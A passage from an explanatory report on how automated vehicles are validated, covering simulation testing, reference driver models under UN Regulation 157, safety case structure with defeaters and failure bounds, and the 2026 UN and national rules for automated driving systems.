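One simulated crash refutes the claim that the vehicle always has a safe plan, if the simulation is accurate and the other road users stayed within *W(s)*. A search that finds no crash is much weaker evidence, because it may never have tried a dangerous combination of conditions. The rule of three doesn't apply to an adversarial search, because the rule requires tests drawn at random from the conditions of interest and the search chooses each test based on earlier results.

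To prove that there are no failures, the developer also has to cover every starting point between the tests. Suppose a run leaves 3 metres between the cars, and the developer can prove that each metre of change in the other car's starting point changes this clearance by at most 2 metres. The run then also proves safety for every starting point less than 1.5 metres away. Enough overlapping runs can prove safety for a whole range of starting distances. The 2-metre limit is difficult to prove, and it fails wherever the planner suddenly switches from braking to swerving.

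Simulation also lets engineers calculate, for every planning cycle, whether a safe plan existed and whether the vehicle had one stored. Road tests can't show this because, unlike a simulator, they don't provide every road user's true position. The search can then look for moments without a safe plan rather than for crashes. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest using reachability analysis to identify the critical moments from which the search learns.

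### The regulation's reference drivers

Some simulated crashes are unavoidable, so a test needs a rule for which ones the vehicle should have prevented. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway but a person must be ready to take over. It came into force in January 2021, initially for speeds up to 60 km/h. The regulation forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it judges which collisions are preventable using a reference driver, a model of a competent and careful human.

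The version published by UNECE, the UN commission whose forum writes these rules, contains two reference drivers, neither of which can steer. In performance model 1, the simulated driver starts to notice a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then increases deceleration to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds. Performance model 2 predicts whether the cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first.

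For example, suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h when a car travelling at 10 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap initially closes at 13.9 m/s. It shrinks by 16 metres before model 1 brakes, by 8 metres while the braking builds up and by 9 metres after that. Model 1 can therefore prevent the collision if the gap was more than about 33 metres when the other car left the middle of its lane. If the gap was 25 metres and the other car moves fully into the lane, model 1 cannot prevent the collision, so the automated car may crash too without failing the comparison.

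The regulation also has a formula for cut-ins, which Mattas and colleagues describe. The system must avoid a collision if the time until impact exceeds *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is half the time needed to lose that speed at 6 m/s², because the gap closes at half the initial speed on average during braking. The second allows for the delay before braking. In the example, the threshold is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres. The time until impact is measured when the other car's front wheel is already 0.3 metres over the lane marking, which is later than in model 1.

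### How careful are the models?

The two reference driver models can give different results for the same cut-in. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both with real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which a slower car cut in abruptly, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

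| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. Ordinary drivers avoided all 24 crashes, but Model 1 failed to prevent 3 of them. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. Model 1 does not account for sideways speed and has a fixed reaction time, so its disadvantage is greatest in the most urgent cases.

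The sample is small, so the 95% interval for that failure rate runs from about 3% to 32%. It also contains only drivers who avoided a crash, which overstates how well people do, but probably not by much, because only 3 of the 685 cut-ins in the original selection were crashes. The drivers weren't especially careful, as two-thirds were under 35. Olleja and colleagues reasonably conclude that model 1 doesn't represent a competent and careful driver in such emergencies. An automated car that crashed in the same three events as model 1 would still match the model's performance.

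Model 2 has the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away. A system held to this standard might have to prevent crashes that no careful human could, or brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts within its lane. But some anticipation is realistic. Mattas and colleagues, who proposed model 2, found drivers in German motorway recordings who slowed gently several seconds before a cut-in.

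Under the UN regulation of 2026, developers may choose how to compare their system with a competent and careful driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as a general concept. It says that no single approach should be presumed better and that manufacturers should explain theirs.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests simulate conflicts that other road users start. The conflicts come from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. Waymo compares its system's collisions and serious injuries with those of a reference driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is never drunk, tired or distracted, and its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent.

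In 2022, Waymo reported a comparison based on reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona, with its system in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It compared the system with NIEON, a model of a human driver who is always attentive, which is a demanding standard because few people are. The system avoided 75% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 62.5% and reduced the risk by 84%. Both shares of avoided crashes are multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been small enough for one or two crashes to account for the difference between them. Waymo also ran the comparison itself, with its own model of the human driver.

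### What "preventable" replaces

A test against a reference driver examines a different claim from the one about safe plans. For every concrete scenario in the test set, it requires that:

if the reference driver avoids a collision, the ADS avoids it too

The claim about safe plans requires a single plan that works against every behaviour in *W(s)*. A concrete scenario usually contains only one behaviour, so a system can pass by luck. In the earlier example of a person standing in the lane, a vehicle that always swerves right passes every test in which the person jumps left.

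A safe plan can also exist when the regulation classifies a collision as unpreventable. Its models can only brake, so a vehicle that followed them would hit a car that cuts in too close, even if the shoulder were empty. An automated vehicle could swerve onto the shoulder, as the BMW did in the Munich experiments. The regulation acknowledges that automated systems may prevent some collisions that its models can't.

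Most importantly, the test starts when the conflict starts, so it takes the ego vehicle's speed and position as given. A more careful driver might have slowed down earlier. Mattas and colleagues call this kind of defensive driving "tactical safety". To test it, engineers can start the simulation half a minute earlier, so the vehicle has to set its own speed and distance before the other car cuts in.

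Mattas and colleagues explain that regulators nevertheless like performance requirements of this kind because developers know what to design for and authorities can check the result fairly easily. But nobody can infer from a pass how many crashes the system will prevent on the road.

### Comparing simulation with reality

A simulated pass is useful only if the real vehicle would behave similarly. Engineers can check this by repeating some of the simulated tests on a track. If the simulated car stops in 24 metres and the real one needs between 24 and 27, a simulated pass with 1 metre to spare is inconclusive. The comparison applies only to similar conditions, so good agreement on dry asphalt is little evidence about braking on wet leaves.

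Different tests need different kinds of realism. A braking test needs an accurate tyre model but can show cars as plain grey boxes, while a camera test needs realistic images. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) proposes partly automating the choice of a simulation set-up that is valid enough for a given test. EU law sets criteria for assessing manufacturers' results from virtual tests.

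### Realistic road users

The simplest way to simulate other drivers is to replay their recorded movements. Olleja and colleagues did this, so the car that cut in never responded to what the model did. Replay is acceptable for the few seconds of a cut-in. In a longer simulation, if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original car did, a recorded driver 20 metres behind may run into it, although a real driver would have braked too. Conversely, a recorded driver may slow down for a car that is no longer there and accidentally make room for the ego vehicle.

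Simulated drivers that respond can be unrealistic in other ways. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published driver model on 3,279 human lane changes. The model was trained on each lane change and then placed in the same conditions. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in most of the others. The paper was about models that help an automated vehicle plan, but models used to simulate traffic need the same check. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds that a model can produce human-like trajectories without responding to others as people do.

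Extra simulation runs can't correct such errors. Suppose crashes happen only when another driver takes more than 1.5 seconds to react. If this applies to 3% of real drivers but only 1% of simulated ones, the estimated crash rate will be a third of the true rate, however many runs are done. *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that BERTHA, a European research project, has developed models meant to represent the diversity of human drivers. To show that such models are good enough for safety tests, researchers would have to compare the simulated drivers' rare behaviour, including how often they react late or brake too hard, with recordings of real drivers.

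### Realistic sensor data

Many simulators skip perception and give the planner a list of objects. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, controllers that were safe with true positions often failed with camera images, so tests with perfect object lists can miss most of the danger. Feng and colleagues added virtual cars to their test vehicle's perception, so their experiments provide little evidence about whether the vehicle would have detected real ones.

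A simulation that includes perception has to generate camera images, lidar points and radar echoes. Engineers can judge their quality by running the same detector on real and simulated versions of the same scenes. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in real night images but only 0.1% in simulated ones, the simulation understates the miss rate by a factor of ten, even if its images look realistic to people.

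Learned simulators generate traffic and sensor data from recordings, which makes it much easier to vary a scene. Waymo wrote in 2025 that its planner, simulator and driving evaluator all build on the same large model. This is efficient, but the three programs can share a weakness, as sensors can. If the recordings contain hardly any wheelchair users, the simulator may rarely generate them, and the evaluator may not detect when the planner handles them badly. Engineers can test for this by staging encounters with wheelchair users on a track and checking whether the simulator predicts what the real vehicle does.

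## How the evidence is assembled into a safety case, and what regulators require

A simulator run, a proof about braking and a crash record support different premises, and none is enough to establish the whole claim. In a safety case, the developer has to explain how they together support that claim.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car can stop from 50 km/h within 27 metres on wet asphalt". Evidence is anything that helps show whether the claim is true, for instance measurements from 200 braking tests. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Engineers usually draw the whole case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

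A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the tree. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, classify defeaters by what they cast doubt on. Suppose a developer claims that a car avoids collisions in city traffic and cites the 127 collision-free experiments with the Munich BMW as evidence.

- A collision in city traffic would rebut the claim.
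- A faulty clock in the data recorder would undermine the evidence.
- The other moving car was simulated, which undercuts the argument from these experiments to real traffic.

The developer can answer a defeater by adding evidence or by narrowing the claim, here to test tracks. If neither works, the safety case should state the defeater as a remaining doubt.

Even a long safety case can be worthless if the people preparing it assume the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its recent safety case had missed a serious fire hazard in the design. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for about 30 years. Searching for defeaters is a partial remedy because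 it requires the team to look for reasons its claim might be false.

### The argument tree for a safe plan

The top claim is that the vehicle always has a plan ready that is safe against every behaviour in *W(s)*. This claim applies while the vehicle drives within its ODD and, if it leaves the ODD, until it has stopped safely. The argument for the claim is the induction proof for stored plans, which holds if its six premises are true, so each premise becomes a sub-claim.

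| Sub-claim | Evidence that could support it | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A safe plan exists in every situation the vehicle can reach | Proof that the vehicle never leaves a set of invariably safe states; braking tests on each kind of surface | Black ice makes the braking assumed in the proof impossible |
| 2. Other road users stay within *W(s)* | Traffic recordings from the same ODD; fleet logs of violations | People take more risks around a car that they know will yield |
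| 3. The planner finds a safe plan or keeps one stored | Proof of the algorithm; machine-checked code; trials with deliberately bad planners | After a driver breaks an assumption, the stored plan may be unsafe and the planner may not find another |
| 4. The vehicle perceives enough | Miss rates against an independent record, in each kind of weather and light | All the sensors miss the same person for the same reason |
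| 5. Software and hardware deliver the plan in time | Timing analysis; deliberate faults; audits against ISO 26262 | One fault disables the main and backup channels together |
| 6. The vehicle is inside its ODD, or detects its exit and stops safely | Boundary tests; fleet simulations; surveys of stopping places | One event, such as a power cut, strands the whole fleet |

A developer can answer some of these defeaters before release. Engineers can program the car to plan for ice wherever ice is plausible, and they can search the wiring for a cable that both channels share. But the developer can't check the defeater for the second premise until a large driverless fleet is in service.

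The defeater for the third premise also depends on the second premise, because the stored plan can become unsafe in this way only if other drivers break the assumptions. An assessor who examined each row separately could accept the planner because its proof is correct and the assumptions because violations are fairly rare, without anyone checking what the planner does after a violation.

### How doubt about the premises adds up

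Let *L* be the event that the vehicle lacks a safe plan at some moment in an hour of driving, and *Fᵢ* the event that premise *i* fails in that hour. According to the proof, *L* can happen only if at least one premise fails. This gives the union bound:

P(L) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F₆)

The rates below are invented to show how the calculation works. In the second column, the developer has widened *W(s)* to include the most common violations, such as hard braking and speeding.

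| Premise that fails | Failures per million hours, narrow *W(s)* | Failures per million hours, wider *W(s)* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A safe plan exists | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Others stay within *W(s)* | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3. Planner | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4. Perception | 100 | 100 |
| 5. Software and hardware | 10 | 10 |
| 6. ODD and stopping | 100 | 100 |
| Upper bound on hours without a safe plan at some moment | 10,220 | 320 |

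Under the narrow assumptions, the vehicle could lack a safe plan as often as once in about 98 hours, or 10,220 times per million hours. A flawless proof of the planner would lower that bound by 0.1 per million hours. The wider assumptions lower it to once in about 3,100 hours, but the car then has to leave longer gaps and wait more often. The bound is not a crash rate, because most moments without a safe plan would pass without a crash.

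The union bound holds even if the premises don't fail independently. If two fail in the same hour, the sum counts that hour twice, which only makes the bound more cautious. But shared causes can make the individual rates wrong. Suppose the engineers measured all six rates only in ordinary weather. Violent storms occupy 1% of driving hours, and in a storm the premises about braking, perception and stopping each fail once in ten hours. The true sum is then about 3,300 failures per million hours, or one every 300 hours, instead of 320 per million. The developer has to measure the rates in storms as well, or exclude storms from the ODD and show that the vehicle detects them in time.

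The calculation also omits any premise that nobody wrote down. For example, a workshop might fit the wrong tyres, an attacker might alter the map, or a passenger might open a door in front of a cyclist. The bound therefore needs an extra term, *P(U)*, for the probability that some unlisted premise fails, and the developer has no direct measurement of it. If an assessor can rule out only values above 1,000 per million hours, the total rises from 320 to 1,320, and about three-quarters of it comes from premises that aren't in the tree. Road testing can slowly reduce this term, because unlisted failures also cause crashes and near-crashes.

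An assessor's doubts add up in the same way. If she is 99% confident in each of six sub-claims, she can be at least 94% confident that all six are true. With 100 sub-claims at 99% each, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Her actual confidence should be higher because many of the claims tend to be true or false together, but she can't calculate it from the tree alone.

### What the existing frameworks ask for

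UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case and an independent assessor to examine it. It lists topics the case must cover, including the definition of the ODD, what happens when the vehicle leaves it, and why the planning is acceptable. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no method of proof. A developer could therefore support the planning claim with an induction proof like the one from Munich, or with statistics from simulation, if the assessor accepts the argument.

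UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose one claim is that lead cars brake harder than 8 m/s² at most once per 1,000 hours on average. The indicator is the number of such events the fleet records. Five in the first 1,000 hours would be a strong warning, since a count that high would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the claim were true.

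ISO/TS 5083 (2025) is international guidance on designing and validating systems at levels 3 and 4. It succeeds a 2020 report, ISO/TR 4804, which listed the capabilities an ADS needs, including creating a collision-free and lawful driving plan. This is close to the claim that the vehicle always has a safe plan, but ISO/TR 4804 doesn't require the plan to work against every behaviour in a stated set. A developer could also claim this capability for a planner that avoids only each road user's most likely motion.

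The University of York's SACE guidance (Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes the boundary of the ODD. The developer describes the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios and defines a safe operating concept, meaning what the system must do to stay safe in that context. A separate stage covers operation outside the context. In a robotaxi's safety case, the developer would have to explain, for instance, what the car does between detecting a fog bank and stopping.

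*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) provides strategies and argument templates for autonomous vehicles, and covers cybersecurity and ethics. Templates make developers less likely to forget a premise that others have already thought of, but are less useful for finding one that the whole industry has overlooked.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) instead makes the absence of unreasonable risk Waymo's top claim. It sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or its operation in service. The backlog of help requests in the San Francisco power cut would belong mainly to the last group. Waymo applies several acceptance criteria and separately reviews the credibility of its evidence and arguments. The company has published the method but not the complete case, so outsiders can judge the structure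 better than the evidence.

All of these frameworks would allow a developer to argue that a safe plan always exists, but none of them requires it.

### Objections to average risk

A developer can argue that risk is reasonable because its fleet crashes less often than human drivers. Koopman and the law professor William Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that an average can hide who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers would be involved in 100 deaths over some distance, 60 inside vehicles and 40 among pedestrians. If an automated fleet reduced deaths inside vehicles to 10 but raised pedestrian deaths to 60, total deaths would fall by 30% while pedestrian deaths rose by 50%.

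Koopman and Widen also object that good safety statistics don't excuse negligence. A driver who passes a stopped school bus can't cite twenty years without a crash as a defence, and Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to owe the same duty of care. Safety regulators already treat cars this way, since they can demand a recall for one dangerous defect in a model that is otherwise safer than average.

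The main reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled many possible futures. In nearly all of them, allowing automated vehicles when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a weaker defence of any particular fleet, because it assumes the fleet is already known to be 10% safer and counts total lives regardless of whose they are.

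Another reply is that developers can break the average down by comparing crash rates separately for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, and Waymo publishes some of these comparisons. But if a group accounts for a tenth of the crashes, the fleet needs about ten times the mileage to estimate that group's rate as precisely as the overall one. Even the overall rate is still uncertain for deaths.

A claim about safe plans answers part of Koopman and Widen's objection, because it applies to every situation, so a developer can't offset a failure at one crossing with good driving elsewhere. The claim can still shift risk onto pedestrians. If *W(s)* excludes people stepping out on red, the car may pass pedestrians at full speed, which puts those who do step out at greater risk.

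### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the same technical requirements in two legal forms, because the large car markets don't all belong to the same agreement. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which requires countries that apply the regulation to recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the global regulation as a non-binding template that each country may adopt through its own rules. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 members of the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour. Thirteen countries voted for the global technical regulation.

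As of October 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it will count as adopted and enter into force after six months, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the members (at least 13 of 62) object. An official quoted in The Straits Times also expected January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date within roughly a month of the vote. The notice doesn't apply to the global technical regulation, which binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into national law.

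### Duties on the road

Both instruments set specific duties in addition to the general standard of a competent and careful human driver. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) divides the driving duties into those for normal (or "nominal"), critical and failure situations. In normal driving, the system must obey the traffic rules and avoid collisions. In a critical situation, such as a car cutting in sharply, it must respond appropriately. After a fault, it must limit the risk, for example by stopping safely.

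The January 2026 draft also stated, without qualification, that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, calls this unachievable because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles cannot stop instantly. It proposes a standard based on unreasonable risk instead.

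The objection is only partly convincing. If a driver pulls out 60 metres ahead on a road with barriers, the automated vehicle may be unable to avoid the crash but doesn't cause it. A blocked view is often a reason to slow down. The prohibition resembles legal safety, which researchers in Munich have shown is achievable if their stated premises hold. The Alliance is right that those premises sometimes fail, and an absolute rule makes no exception for a car that causes a crash because of a fault no reasonable engineer would have found.

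The prohibition also depends on deciding afterwards what caused a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises guidance on this that SAE proposed in May 2026. The manufacturer must analyse the root cause of any collision involving the ADS during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's tests. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the causes. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would no longer list a collision as an example of failing to meet the requirements, because an obstacle can appear too suddenly for any car to avoid.

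Under the January draft, a vehicle must remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. This rule would have prohibited the Cruise car from pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it. But it would also keep a lightly damaged car in a live lane, where other drivers might hit it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that in many parts of the United States it may be some time before anyone arrives. Neither staying put nor pulling over is safest after every crash, because the better choice depends on whether the car can tell that the ground beneath it is clear.

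### Measuring a careful driver

The industry's objection to the human benchmark is stronger. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the January draft doesn't define the baseline driver or explain how a manufacturer should demonstrate equivalence. The definition matters because two reference drivers in the older lane-keeping regulation, both models of a careful driver, braked more than a second apart in the same events.

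UNECE's draft guidance leaves the choice of method to manufacturers, who would have to account for national differences and use appropriate data on human drivers. This flexibility is sensible for a new technology, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a comparison that its car passes. An authority can catch this only if it has the expertise to ask why the manufacturer rejected the other methods.

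The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation takes effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum will consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. The first applicants for approval may therefore have to interpret "competent and careful" before the guidance is final.

The Alliance would prefer measurable tests in defined scenarios. Compliance with a fixed list of tests is easier to verify, and two laboratories should get the same result, but a developer could tune its system to the list. The UN approach covers more of the vehicle's behaviour and relies more on the assessor's judgement.

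### Safety cases, audits and monitoring

The rules require evidence about the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a documented way of finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. Authorities audit this system. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. It then submits a safety case, which a national approval authority reviews under Regulation 185. According to Inside Global Tech, countries that use the global technical regulation may appoint a different assessor. Regulators also check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

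These requirements matter for premises that no road test can cover. For example, an auditor can ask how the company chose its assumed maximum braking for lead cars and who must approve a change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that regulating such processes sets no minimum level of performance and depends on the judgement of the people involved, including outside reviewers. The Nimrod case supports the concern about judgement, but the alternative is to let the manufacturer judge its own work, which also depends on judgement and involves fewer reviewers.

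After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, store safety-relevant data and report certain events. In the January draft, reportable events included an injury that needed medical attention and a car that needed towing. The Alliance thinks these criteria are too broad, because an injury might need only a bandage and a robotaxi may need a tow truck after minor damage to a sensor. The criteria also can't establish that a vehicle always has a safe plan, because they miss every time a vehicle has no safe plan but no harm results.

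Safety performance indicators could fill this gap. GlobalAutoRegs reports a proposal to add several documents about them to the UN guidance, including SAE's J3237 on measuring driving performance. A manufacturer could use the number of failed plan checks or broken assumptions as an indicator and report it to the authority.

### National rules

**United States.** Inside Global Tech reports that no federal safety rule specifically for ADSs was in force in May 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be objective, so "competent and careful" would be hard to write into a federal standard. The Alliance suggests separating the measurable requirements from documentation and reporting duties, which could go into a different kind of regulation. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement are expected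 to begin incorporating all or part of the UN text or explain in writing why they are not. Meanwhile, states such as California use permits to control where driverless cars may operate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also creates systems for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising cars in use. Gardner reported in July 2026 that much of the detailed legislation was still to come, and he expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements.

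**European Union.** The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The ETSC, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, welcomed the draft's requirement that vehicles anticipate danger, but objected that the tests did not explicitly assess this. A car could then pass the tests by braking well once a child appears from behind parked vans, even if it had approached the vans too fast. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate Regulation 185 into its own system.

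China's mandatory standard GB 44721, published on 30 July 2026, covers level 3 and level 4 systems. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the person behind the wheel of a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Qianlong's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), quoting the industry ministry, says the standard covers the core of the UN text and adds uniform test scenarios. China has combined a safety case with something like the measurable tests that American carmakers want.

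### Whether any rule requires a safe plan at every moment

These rules require acceptable risk, a comparison with a careful driver and adequate evidence, but none requires a manufacturer to prove that a safe plan always exists. A manufacturer could meet all these requirements with a learned planner and good statistics, without defining *W(s)* or storing a verified emergency motion.

The prohibition on causing collisions comes closest to requiring a safe plan, but it doesn't cover collisions that could have happened and didn't. If a car follows a lorry at two metres for an hour and the lorry never brakes, the car causes no collision, even though it has no safe plan for most of that hour. An authority could still reject the car because a careful human wouldn't drive that way.

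The EU's rule for self-parking cars is also strict, requiring them to avoid every collision in their direction of driving. Although the 30 km/h limit makes a mathematical proof more feasible, the authority doesn't require one and instead assesses whether the car meets technical requirements.

A proof could still make approval easier. If a manufacturer proves that its safety layer accepts only plans with a verified emergency stop, the assessor can spend less time on the planner's millions of parameters and more on perception, behavioural assumptions and stopping places.

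The forum's working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to both instruments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At its December 2026 meeting in The Hague, the group is due to discuss how to assess a competent and careful driver, and how to deal with end-to-end systems, whose planning is hardest to inspect.
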